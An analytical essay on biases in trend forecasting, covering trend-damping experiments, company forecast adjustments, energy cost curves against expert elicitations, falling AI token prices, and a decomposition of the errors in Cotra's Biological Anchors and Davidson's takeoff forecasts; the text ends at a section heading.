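People also damp trends they can see clearly. Lawrence and Makridakis (1989) found that forecasts tended to fall below upward trend lines and above downward ones. One explanation was that people start from the last data point and don't move far enough from it.

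*Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013) tested this explanation in three online experiments. Each chart showed 50 past values for a company, and participants clicked to forecast the next eight. In the first experiment, with 662 people in the analysis, participants forecast too low on curves that were steepening sharply and too high on curves that were levelling off. In the second, 243 people continued straight lines. On average, they continued the steepest line, which rose by 6.2 pixels a period, at 5.42, and the shallowest, which rose by 0.6, at 0.89. When the points were more scattered, the averages moved further from the true slopes, to 4.89 and 1.20.

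Harvey and Reimers propose that people pull every trend towards a growth rate they regard as normal. This would explain why people made the shallow lines steeper, which moving too little from the last point cannot explain. The rate they regard as normal depends partly on what they have just seen. Participants continued a line with a slope of 3.8 at 3.34 if the other lines in the session were shallower, and at 3.68 if the others were steeper.

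Expectations from outside the session also affect forecasts. In the third experiment, each person saw only one series, and the 965 people in the analysis still damped straight and accelerating trends. The opposite error on flattening curves was weak and disappeared when the researchers kept the most extreme answers. Harvey and Reimers also describe an experiment by Keren (1983), in which Canadians and Israelis forecast food prices that were rising exponentially. Both groups guessed too low, but the Israelis were much closer, which Keren attributed to their having lived with higher inflation.

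These results give a rough idea of the error that might remain on the logarithmic charts AI forecasters use. METR's 143-day doubling time implies a 5.9-fold rise over a year. A forecaster who drew the slope 13% too shallow, as participants did with the steepest line, would predict a 4.7-fold rise, about 20% too low. A β of 0.2 would reduce the predicted rise much further, to 1.4-fold. Over three years, the 13% slope error would leave the forecast at about half the extrapolation. Any correction should therefore apply to the slope and not to the final number, because the percentage error in the final number grows over time even if the slope error is constant.

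### When damping is sensible

The curves in these experiments kept following their formulas, so any damping counted as an error. Real growth often slows as it uses up resources or runs out of new people to reach. Harvey and Reimers list examples ranging from animal populations to the spread of technologies, and they argue that people damp trends because they have learned from experience that growth slows.

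Tests of statistical forecasts support damping a trend, which means gradually flattening it. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, built a method that does this and tested it on 1,001 real series. It was more accurate than methods that continued the trend in a straight line, particularly for forecasts far ahead. A later competition with 3,003 series, which Harvey and Reimers cite, gave the same result. Some damping would be a good default for an expert who knew nothing about a series except its past.

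Damping is a good default for AI if AI trends behave like the average of those series. So far METR's has not, since the time horizon grew faster than its long-run trend instead of slowing as damping would have predicted. That is only one trend over a short period, and a limit on chips, power or money could still slow it. But a forecaster who damps should be able to name the limit and say roughly when it will take effect, because the average behaviour of thousands of other series is weak evidence about a trend whose causes people can study directly.

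The company data also give little support for routinely damping trends. Fildes and colleagues found that adjustments in the same direction as the latest movement in sales cut the median error by 6.1 percentage points after a rise and 12.1 after a fall, while adjustments in the opposite direction made little difference to accuracy. However, these forecasts covered only one period ahead, and damping helps most at longer range.

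### What to expect from AI experts

Sales planners tend to forecast too high and laboratory participants too low because their tasks differ. A planner starts with a forecast for the next week or month, a period too short for compounding to matter much, and adds the effect of a particular event, such as a promotion, that colleagues in marketing want to succeed. The usual mistake is to overestimate that effect. A laboratory participant who is shown an exponential curve has no event to add and nothing to gain from a high answer. The task is to work out how repeated growth builds up, which people usually underestimate when they get it wrong.

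Harvey and Reimers partly isolated the effect of wanting an outcome. In their third experiment, people forecast higher values when the chart was labelled "profit" than when it was labelled "losses". The average difference was only about 2.5 pixels, on charts where the series had moved by about 300 pixels. A chart label is a much weaker incentive than a planner's job, so this difference probably understates the effect of real stakes.

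AI experts have something in common with both groups. They know that the curves are exponential and usually calculate with them, so they should avoid the huge errors of the 1975 experiments when forecasting the plotted quantity itself. They risk such errors again when they use a trend to predict something they have not plotted. For example, an expert may correctly calculate that time horizons will grow sixfold, then judge by feel what such a system could do in an office. Experts may also adjust a steep trend towards a rate that seems more normal to them, and those who have spent years watching slower technologies will probably do this more than those who work with the newest models.

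If people pull all trends towards a familiar rate, they should overestimate slow ones. Someone used to AI benchmarks might expect businesses to adopt AI, or laws to change, faster than they do. The experiments therefore suggest that the same expert may underestimate fast-growing measures of capability and overestimate slow-moving measures of use.

Forecasters' stakes can also bias them in either direction. A founder raising money has a reason to want fast progress, and the sales data suggest that they will overestimate the effect of a new method or product. Someone who fears the technology may hope for slow progress. None of the participants in these studies were forecasting AI, and company planners learn within weeks whether they were right, so these predictions still need to be tested against AI forecasts.

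### Remedies that researchers have tested

The best-supported remedy is the OTexts rule of adjusting only for information that the baseline lacks. In their review of earlier experiments, Fildes and colleagues report that people often adjust without such information because they see patterns in random variation, and that this reduces accuracy. In one experiment (Lim and O'Connor, 1995), participants kept doing so even when the screen showed that it was costing them money. Adjustments for a known event usually helped if the information was reliable and the series was not too noisy. For AI, a forecaster could justify lowering a forecast because of a confirmed delay to a large data centre, but not because the line feels too steep.

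A ban on small adjustments is not an adequate substitute. The working paper tested such a ban by cancelling the smallest half of the adjustments in held-out later data. Mean errors for upward adjustments barely fell at the retailer and rose at the manufacturers. Mean errors for downward adjustments rose in both groups, because many of the small changes had been in the right direction.

Recording the reasons for adjustments should help forecasters learn which kinds of information they misread. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey, 69% of companies claimed to do this, but none of the four companies they observed kept the information in a useful form. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that removing half of the non-retailers' upward adjustments that went in the wrong direction would have reduced the mean error by 7 percentage points. The calculation used hindsight to find those adjustments, so this is a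 gain that useful records might make possible, and no company had yet achieved it.

A short reminder has some effect on people's tendency to underestimate growth. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers and colleagues (2020) told a randomly chosen group that people often assume steady growth, when coronavirus cases were doubling every three days. The reminder changed the group's estimates (p = 0.003), mainly in how sharply they curved. Because it also gave the doubling time, the experiment does not establish that a warning about bias would work alone.

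Blattberg and Hoch (1990) proposed giving the model's forecast and the manager's 50% weight each. They studied companies that combined separate forecasts from the two. In the four supply-chain companies, the managers had already seen the model's forecast, so averaging halved their adjustments. On held-out data, this reduced the mean error of the manufacturers' upward-adjusted forecasts from 42.5% to 38.1% and the retailer's from 47.7% to 38.5%, but it increased the error of the retailer's downward-adjusted forecasts from 23.6% to 27.8%.

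Whether the rule works depends on the ratio *a*, the adjustment made divided by the ideal one. Averaging a forecast with its baseline on the log scale halves *a*, which reduces the error only if *a* is negative or above 4/3. The rule therefore helps experts who adjust in the wrong direction or go well past the right amount, but hurts those who adjust too little in the right direction. For example, if Cotra's forecast of the time horizon was too low even after she raised it, averaging it with the trend would have made it worse.

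Fildes and colleagues got the best results overall by estimating separate weights for upward and downward adjustments from each company's past record. For upward adjustments at the manufacturers, this reduced the mean error to 32.9%, about the same as the unadjusted baseline's 32.3%, and the median error was lower than the baseline's. The method needs hundreds of past adjustments with known outcomes, and it can fail if forecasters change their habits or start to exaggerate their adjustments because they expect the correction.

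## Expert forecasts and cost curves compared

Energy researchers have collected many old expert forecasts of what solar panels, wind turbines and batteries would cost. Because the actual costs are now known, they can compare the accuracy of those forecasts with that of predictions from a simple curve fitted to the data available at the time. Most of these comparisons use one of two curves.

### Two rules for falling costs

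Moore's law, in its general form, has cost falling by the same percentage every year:

p(t) = p(0) e^(μt)

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimate that the natural logarithm of solar module cost falls by 0.10 a year. Modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Extending this trend 17 years to 2030 gives 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or $0.15 per watt.

Under the experience curve, cost depends on cumulative production, Q:

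p = p₀(Q/Q₀)^(−b), where b = −log₂(1 − r)

*Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* puts r, the fall in cost per doubling, at 28% for batteries, which makes b about 0.47. A battery pack that costs $100 per kilowatt-hour would then cost $72 after one doubling and $27 after four. The paper forecasts $27 for 2050, but it also reports that production grows by 60% a year. At that rate four doublings take only about six years, so the 2050 forecast seems to depend on growth slowing a great deal.

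The choice between the experience curve and Moore's law usually matters less than one might expect. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six rules on 62 technologies and found that the experience curve did best, with Moore's law doing almost as well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one rule's forecast is too high, the other's usually is too, by a similar amount, so switching between them is a poor check on a baseline forecast.

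Cost projections can depend heavily on what the analyst counts as one technology. *The structure of technological learning* examined equipment that makes hydrogen by electrolysis and found that projections with the same learning rate differed substantially depending on whether the analyst assumed that experience with one design, or in one region, lowered costs in the others.

### Error bands from past forecasts

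Every trend forecast misses by some amount, so to judge an expert's departure from the trend we need to know how large a miss is normal. Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Each year, y changes by μ plus a random shock, n. Later years do not cancel the shock, so the forecast starts from the latest price and not from a line fitted through all the past prices. Suppose the shocks have a standard deviation of K, and the forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes. The variance of the error τ years ahead is then roughly

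K²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from new shocks that accumulate after the forecast is made. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated slope, and it is the larger of the two whenever the forecast covers a longer period than the data.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula for forecast errors on historical data from 53 technologies. For every possible starting year, they estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the forecast horizon as expected, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted, because an unusually good or bad year tended to be followed by another. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this pattern, the predicted error ranges matched the actual errors well.

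Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts of up to 11 years. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than the trend implied. This modestly supports damping long-range forecasts, although few of their series were long enough to test it. The test also makes extrapolation look slightly more accurate than it would have been in practice. They dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear power, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, and a forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop.

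For solar modules, they used 33 yearly changes and a K of 0.15. Their full formula, including the allowance for persistent shocks, gives these bands from the 2013 price:

| Year | Central forecast, per watt | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.01 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.29 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

The top of the range is less than twice the bottom in 2014 but about 60 times the bottom by 2030. Even so, Farmer and Lafond estimated only about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

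Suppose an expert in 2013 had forecast $0.50 for 2023, when the trend gave $0.30. On the log scale that is an adjustment of 0.51, or 0.7 standard deviations for a ten-year forecast. Trends often miss by that much, so the expert would not have needed an extraordinary reason for the adjustment, and a single outcome could not show whether it was wise. The same adjustment for 2014 would have meant forecasting $1.23, which is 3.3 standard deviations from the trend. The expert would then have needed strong evidence of, say, a severe silicon shortage.

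The bands can also be used to check an expert's stated uncertainty. Someone who was 90% sure in 2013 that the 2023 price would be between $0.45 and $0.55 claimed far more precision than the trend's record supports, and should have been able to name the information that justified it.

### Experts compared with the curves

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct test. It compared forecasts from expert elicitations, which are structured surveys asking specialists for a range of possible future costs, with forecasts from four versions of the two cost rules. Both were scored against costs in 2019. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the six technologies as nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell.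 The study's database of elicitations runs from 2007 to 2016, and the longest forecasts it compared were for ten years ahead.

The curves did better. Their central forecasts were closer to the observed cost for five of the six technologies, and their 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained it much more often than the experts' ranges did. But both methods were usually wrong in the same direction. For five of the six technologies, the central forecasts were above the 2019 cost, so they underestimated progress. (With costs, a positive signed error means too little progress, the reverse of a benchmark score.)

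If the curves were closer than the experts' forecasts for five technologies and the forecasts were too high for five, both must be true of at least four. For those four, the curve's cost estimate was too high and the experts' was even higher. Relative to the curve, the experts adjusted in the wrong direction, although they may never have looked at it.

CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models generally beat experts. They studied only six technologies, and some of the experts' ranges included the outcome. The technologies were also related, and the researchers think new policies and changing markets pushed costs down across the energy sector. The five misses in the same direction may therefore count as little more than one independent error.

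### Twenty-nine hundred solar projections

Solar power has the largest record of published projections. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections from nine teams that build combined models of the economy and the climate. The cost of solar systems fell by 15% a year between 2010 and 2020. The teams had projected an average fall of 2.6% a year, and none had projected a fall of as much as 6% a year.

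Way and colleagues estimate that solar costs have fallen by about 10% a year over the long run, which gives a rough baseline. After ten years, that trend would leave costs at 35% of their starting level. The average projection left them at 77%, and the true figure was 20%. On a natural log scale, the average projection was 1.36 too high. Error in the trend accounts for 0.57 of that, and the modellers' departure from the trend accounts for 0.79.

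Many of these models contain an experience curve, but the teams depart from it by adding limits on how quickly the world can install solar power and a floor below which its cost cannot fall. Without any limits, the models would project solar being deployed faster than is physically or socially plausible. Actual costs have repeatedly fallen below the floors, however, and Way and colleagues know of no evidence for having floors at all. A 2010 forecast by another group, which used a plain experience curve, came much closer to the 2020 cost than any of the modellers' projections from that time.

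It is a little unfair to grade these figures as forecasts, because the modellers present them as projections of what would happen under stated assumptions. The 2,905 runs also came from only nine teams, so their errors are not independent. But governments use the projections to plan, and every limit in the models pushed projected costs in the same direction. An AI forecaster who adds a ceiling to a capability trend is doing something similar, and the solar record is a reason to ask what evidence supports the ceiling's height.

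Battery forecasts lagged even further behind actual prices. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks. The forecasts varied widely, but the best-fitting curve through them reached about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Battery packs reached that price in 2024.

### Where the curves also missed, and where experts were too hopeful

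Later evidence makes the curves' record look less impressive than solar alone would suggest. Onshore wind costs fell by about a third between 2014 and 2019. The decline per doubling of capacity was two to four times the long-run rate, so the experience curve would have missed by about as much as wind specialists did. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) tested an experience curve with error bands on the cost of wind turbines. The curve's forecasts tended to be higher than the observed costs, but simulations showed that a perfectly specified model could have done the same by chance.

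Prices can also change suddenly. pv magazine describes a review of 40 studies containing 150 cost scenarios. A few of them tracked the price of large solar plants from 2020 to 2022, but none included the sharp fall that followed. The same article reports that the research firm BloombergNEF's first-quarter forecasts of solar installations have averaged about 10% below actual installations since 2011. These forecasts are of volume rather than cost, but they are a rare example of a bias that is fairly stable in size, so a reader could have corrected them by adding about a tenth.

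Experts have also been too optimistic about some technologies. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low for several decades, by a factor of about three. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in a 2022 tournament were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture. Solar modules and battery cells are mass-produced, while a nuclear plant is a large construction project. Meng and colleagues found a related pattern in forecasts for 2030, with cost curves giving lower costs than the experts for more modular technologies and higher costs for less modular ones. We would expect this if experts pull every trend towards a familiar rate, as people did with the charts in Harvey and Reimers' experiments.

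Fear of ridicule may also make experts' cost forecasts too cautious. Ajay Gambhir of Imperial College London found that offshore wind costs fell much faster than any of the 2014 forecasts he checked had predicted. He told Quartz that an expert who predicts an 80% fall within ten years risks ridicule, even though solar costs have already fallen that fast. He also thought prices might still hit a floor, since a polysilicon shortage had pushed solar prices up in early 2021.

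One remedy is to ask experts about the equipment itself, so that they don't have to work out how cost savings compound. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising, and researchers convert the ratings into a learning rate using data from other technologies. In checks against the past costs of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

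### What has happened to the price of AI

The price of computation has one of the longest records of any technology. In Farmer and Lafond's data, transistor costs fell by 39% a year over 38 years and computer memory by 36%. Long-range models such as Biological Anchors depend on an assumption about the price of computation. But a chip buyer also pays for the design and the seller's profit, so the price of AI computation may fall more slowly than transistor costs.

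The price of using a finished model has fallen much faster. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Epoch AI tracked the lowest price at which any model could match the scores of well-known models on six benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, the small model Phi 4 scored 53% at $0.12 per million. The price fell 27-fold per year between those two models, while Epoch AI's fitted line gives 40-fold.

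Across all the benchmarks and score levels, the declines Epoch AI estimates range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The steepest is for matching GPT-4o on the same science questions, and it is based on four models released within seven months. Epoch AI doubts whether the fastest declines, all of them recent, will last.

That series ends in February 2025. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) extends the record of token prices to 2026 and finds that they have fallen about 600-fold since 2020, or nearly threefold a year. Prices fall more slowly within a market tier, halving every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. These rates of decline are much lower than Epoch AI's because they track a category of product whose quality keeps improving. The table also includes two estimates from earlier work, quoted in *The Price of Progress* (2025), of the cost of a correct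 answer on mathematics tests.

| What stays fixed | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's score on science questions (Epoch AI) | 40-fold |
| A correct answer on MATH 500 | 24.5-fold |
| A correct answer on AIME 2024, a harder test | 3.2-fold |
| Economy tier of the market (Du) | 1.9-fold |
| Middle tier of the market (Du) | 1.6-fold |

Over two years, a $1 price would fall to less than a tenth of a cent at the first rate and to 41 cents at the last.

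### Few forecasts to grade

Expert forecasts of AI prices that state a number and a date are hard to find, so there is no good counterpart to Meng and colleagues' comparison. More typically, the venture capital firm a16z predicted that the cost of running language models would keep falling, but perhaps more slowly, because some sources of savings might run out, such as quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely). The firm gave a reason for damping the trend but no rate or date, so nobody can say whether it damped too much.

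A gradable forecast would name the test, the score, the kind of price and the date. For example, it might predict the lowest list price at the end of 2027 for a model that scores at least 50% on GPQA Diamond. The forecaster would also have to publish the baseline trend, because the rates in the table differ from each other by far more than most experts would adjust any one of them.

Even then, we would learn little from a single result. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger yearly shocks, whose size, K, is about 0.02 − 0.76μ. The fastest in their data was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell 2.3-fold a year. For a price that falls threefold a year, this formula gives a K of 0.85. The 95% range one year ahead would then run from under a fifth of the central forecast to more than five times it. If AI prices are as noisy as that, a forecast that differs from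 the trend by a factor of two is well within the normal range.

### Why AI has no equivalent of a watt

A watt of solar capacity means the same thing in 1980 and 2020, so a fall in its price is easy to interpret. Farmer and Lafond say that finding such constant units is a problem throughout technology forecasting, and mention television sets, which improved so much that the price of one set is a poor measure of progress. The problem is severe in AI. In June 2023 a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo beat GPT-4's original score on HumanEval, a programming test, at less than a tenth of the price. By that measure, the price of GPT-4's ability had fallen more than tenfold in three months. But on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 68% in both March and November of that year, compared with GPT-4's 86%, so almost nobody would have considered it a cheap replacement for GPT-4.

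The best available performance may not be getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues) found that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models. A company that always wants the newest model could see its bill rise while the price of matching last year's performance falls sharply. One expert could therefore correctly forecast a rise in the company's bill while another correctly forecasts a fall in the price of a fixed score.

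Prices also include a profit margin. According to a16z, competition from openly available models has reduced margins, and that source of savings runs out when margins reach zero. A trend fitted to prices while margins are shrinking will be too steep once they stop, even if the technology keeps improving at the same rate.

The experience curve is even harder to apply because it needs a measure of cumulative production, and neither tokens sold, models trained nor computation performed is the obvious choice. The AI records are also short. Epoch AI's series covers about three years, whereas Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes for solar modules. In any forecast more than three years ahead, the error from misestimating the slope would therefore be larger than the error from accumulated shocks.

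## The Biological Anchors forecast

Some forecasts combine several such trends over decades. The best known is Biological Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 while at the funder Open Philanthropy, several years before her one-year forecasts. It estimates when transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, will arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Nobody can check the predicted date yet, but later measurements exist for several of the inputs. For one of them, Cotra recorded the trend she started from, how she changed it and why, which forecasters rarely do.

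### How the model produces a date

The model estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, then finds the year in which a developer could afford that much. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, uses this formula for the requirement:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the AI performs in a subjective second, which is one second of running at human speed. H, the effective horizon, is the number of subjective seconds that each training example takes. K × P^α is the number of training examples, which rises with P, the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts).

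Cotra centred F on 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. To estimate P, she reasoned that common kinds of network perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter on each pass, and that working at human speed would take 0.1 to 10 passes a second. That implies between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters, and she settled on about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She was least sure of H, which she thought could be anywhere from one second to several years. Her median estimate of the compute required ranges from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on H.

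These estimates supply three of her six anchors. The other three start from the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, the size of the human genome, and the computation performed by all animal brains over the course of evolution. She makes separate assumptions for each anchor about how fast better algorithms will reduce the computation required and how far they can reduce it.

| Anchor | Median requirement in 2020, FLOP | Time for requirement to halve | Largest reduction by 2100 |
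|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

The amount of computation a developer can buy depends on its spending and on the price of computation. In 2020 the largest known training runs cost a few million dollars each, according to *Fermi estimate of future training runs*. Cotra assumed that spending on the largest run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double about every two years until it reached 1% of the leading economy's output. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. At 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2025, $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

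For each year, the model calculates the probability that the affordable computation meets the reduced requirement. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports a probability of about 46% by 2050 for Cotra's best-guess version. She also named 2050 as her overall median.

Epoch AI's *Direct approach* points out two weaknesses. The estimates of required computation span more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and models of this type usually forecast only human-level AI, with no earlier milestones to test them against. A backtest like those for benchmark scores is therefore impossible, and only the inputs can be checked early.

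### How Cotra adjusted the efficiency trend

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper, Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019, stopping each when it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 model, and recorded how much computation that took. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The computation required had halved roughly every 16 months, so efficiency had improved about 1.68-fold a year.

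Cotra had two other pieces of evidence. One was that the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems had halved about every 13 months over 21 years. The other was Katja Grace's 2013 review of six fields. Cotra chose not to examine it in detail and relied on a colleague's reading that its halving times ranged from 13 to 36 months.

Cotra lengthened the 16-month halving time to between two and three and a half years. On a log scale, this kept about two-thirds of the trend's slope at the fast end and 38% at the slow end. Scott Alexander reprints her reasons in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). She thought both sources might overstate progress because they covered narrow problems with simple benchmarks that many researchers could work on directly. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so efficiency at that task could improve only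 through work on other things. Such a model might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement, so halving the compute needed for one would not halve the total.

She acknowledged that the basis was weak. She had spent the least time on this input of her four main ones. She saw "massive room for judgment" in how far to move the figure, and expected some readers to prefer moving it the other way.

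Her reasons were sensible, but the source could also understate progress. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy task, and researchers had already found many of the ways to do it with less compute. Alexander reports that later research found about a tenfold difference in the measured speed of progress between easy and hard tasks. Leading AI models work on hard tasks, where researchers have more compute savings left to find.

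A wider search would not necessarily have given Cotra a better baseline. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reviews estimates from across computer science and finds that they vary a lot but are often equivalent to doubling the available computation every one to two years. That means multiplying it by 1.4 to 2 each year, and Hernandez and Brown's figure is near the middle of that range.

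### Davidson's version and Crox's review

Tom Davidson's 2023 model (*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*) keeps Cotra's method for estimating the compute needed to train artificial general intelligence (AGI) and adds two feedback effects. Spending accelerates as AGI gets closer, which speeds up progress in hardware and algorithms, and AI takes over part of the research before it can do all of it. Davidson's best guess was that training AGI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. According to Scott Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* on Astral Codex Ten, Davidson expected AI to go from 20% to 100% of jobs in about three years, and his changes to the model moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

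John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch AI's measurements in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025). The original interactive model predicted full automation of the economy around 2040, with effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's figures implied growth of about 12-fold a year, because physical compute was growing four- to fivefold and algorithms were improving threefold. Entering the faster growth rate moved the predicted date to late 2034.

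Crox also lowered the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP. He argued that AI systems of 2024, trained with roughly 10^27, could already automate around 2.5% of AI research tasks, and that in Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% takes only about six orders of magnitude more effective compute. This change alone gave a date of 2032, and combining it with the previous one gave late 2028. Crox then allowed for slower growth in spending and computed scenarios with dates from 2026 to 2035, averaging 2030.

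Alexander attributes the forecast's entire shift to 2030 to Epoch AI's growth figures, and says that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current views. Crox attributes only about half of the shift to those figures. The other half depends on the 2.5%, which he admits is hard to support with data. The updated model's agreement with current opinion is therefore weaker evidence for the method than Alexander suggests.

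### Splitting the error

Alexander gives a single set of growth rates for Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts, in which effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, including a 1.3-fold gain from algorithms. The actual growth was 10.7-fold a year, including a threefold gain from algorithms. Dividing out the algorithmic gains leaves physical compute growing 2.8-fold a year in the forecasts and 3.6-fold in reality. Alexander says the forecasts were close on spending and the price of computation but left out the growing length of training runs.

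GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Alexander estimates that transformative AI would take about twelve orders of magnitude more. If effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, reaching that level takes 12/log₁₀(g) years. The table corrects one input at a time.

| Inputs | Gain from algorithms per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to cross the gap |
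|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 1.3-fold | 3.6-fold | 21.6 |
| With the unadjusted 16-month trend | 1.68-fold | 4.7-fold | 18.0 |
| With the observed gain from algorithms | 3-fold | 8.3-fold | 13.1 |
| With observed physical compute as well | 3-fold | 10.7-fold | 11.7 |

Cotra's adjustment added 3.6 years to the error. The trend she started from was too slow, which added another 4.9 years, and the error in physical compute added 1.4. These sizes depend on the order in which the corrections are made, so logarithms of the growth rates give a fairer split. Measured that way, the source trend accounts for 53% of the total error, the adjustment for 24% and physical compute for 23%. For algorithmic progress the ratio *a* is −0.44, which means that Cotra moved the figure in the wrong direction, by 44% of the correction it needed.

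Several of these inputs are rough. The 1.3-fold figure blends Cotra's separate assumptions for the six anchors. Her adjustment would have accounted for 2.3 years of the error with a two-year halving time and 4.1 years with a three-year one, both less than the 4.9 years from the source trend. Crox's own growth figures, 2.5-fold for Davidson's model and 12-fold for the outcome, give a much larger total error, with crossing times of 30 and 11 years. The threefold "observed" gain is also an estimate from data for 2012 to 2023, much of which predates Cotra's forecast.

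Because the calculation also assumes constant growth, it closes the gap in about 2042, roughly a decade before Cotra's median. In her model, spending grows more slowly after 2025, and most long-range projections include a similar slowdown. In Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*, for example, the computation used in the largest training run grows 3.6-fold a year from 2025 to 2030 but only 1.9-fold a year in the 2040s.

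Cotra also capped algorithmic gains, at a 1,000-fold reduction in the requirement by 2100 for the medium-horizon anchor. If the requirement halved every two years, it would fall that far in about 20 years. At the observed rate of threefold a year, it would take just over six, so algorithmic gains had reached the ceiling by 2026. Raising the rate without raising the ceiling would therefore have barely changed the chance of success in 2050 under that anchor. The ceiling was a second adjustment towards slower progress, like the cost floors in the solar models, and the 24% above does not include it.

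### Newer estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers still disagree about how fast algorithms improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed in training halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithms improve about fourfold a year. *The Price of Progress* estimates about threefold a year from the prices of open models, after removing the fall in hardware prices. These figures look alike, but they support one another less than they seem to because they measure different things.

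Other recent estimates are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate the gain at about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) estimates that the computation needed to reach a fixed capability falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a higher estimate, 16- to 60-fold a year. It covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes improvements made after the main training run, and fits a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least computation so far. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objects that the result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of computation to make up for inefficient algorithms. The commenter argues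 that later models can match these with much less computation, which makes the best algorithms seem to improve faster than they do, and expects the estimate would be close to earlier ones without those models.

The table repeats the calculation for different efficiency gains, with physical compute growing 2.8-fold a year, as Cotra and Davidson expected. The last column shows the adjustment's share of the error in algorithmic progress alone.

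| Estimated gain from algorithms per year | Years to cross the gap | Share of error from Cotra's adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (*Algorithmic progress in language models*) | 13.1 | 31% |
| 6-fold (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 9.8 | 17% |
| 16-fold (MIRI, low) | 7.3 | 10% |
| 60-fold (MIRI, high) | 5.4 | 7% |

The higher the true rate, the more of the error comes from the baseline. The rates in the last two rows are probably too high for this purpose, because they measure how quickly others catch up with an existing model, while Cotra needed to know how efficient the first model to reach a new level would be.

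### What became of the objections

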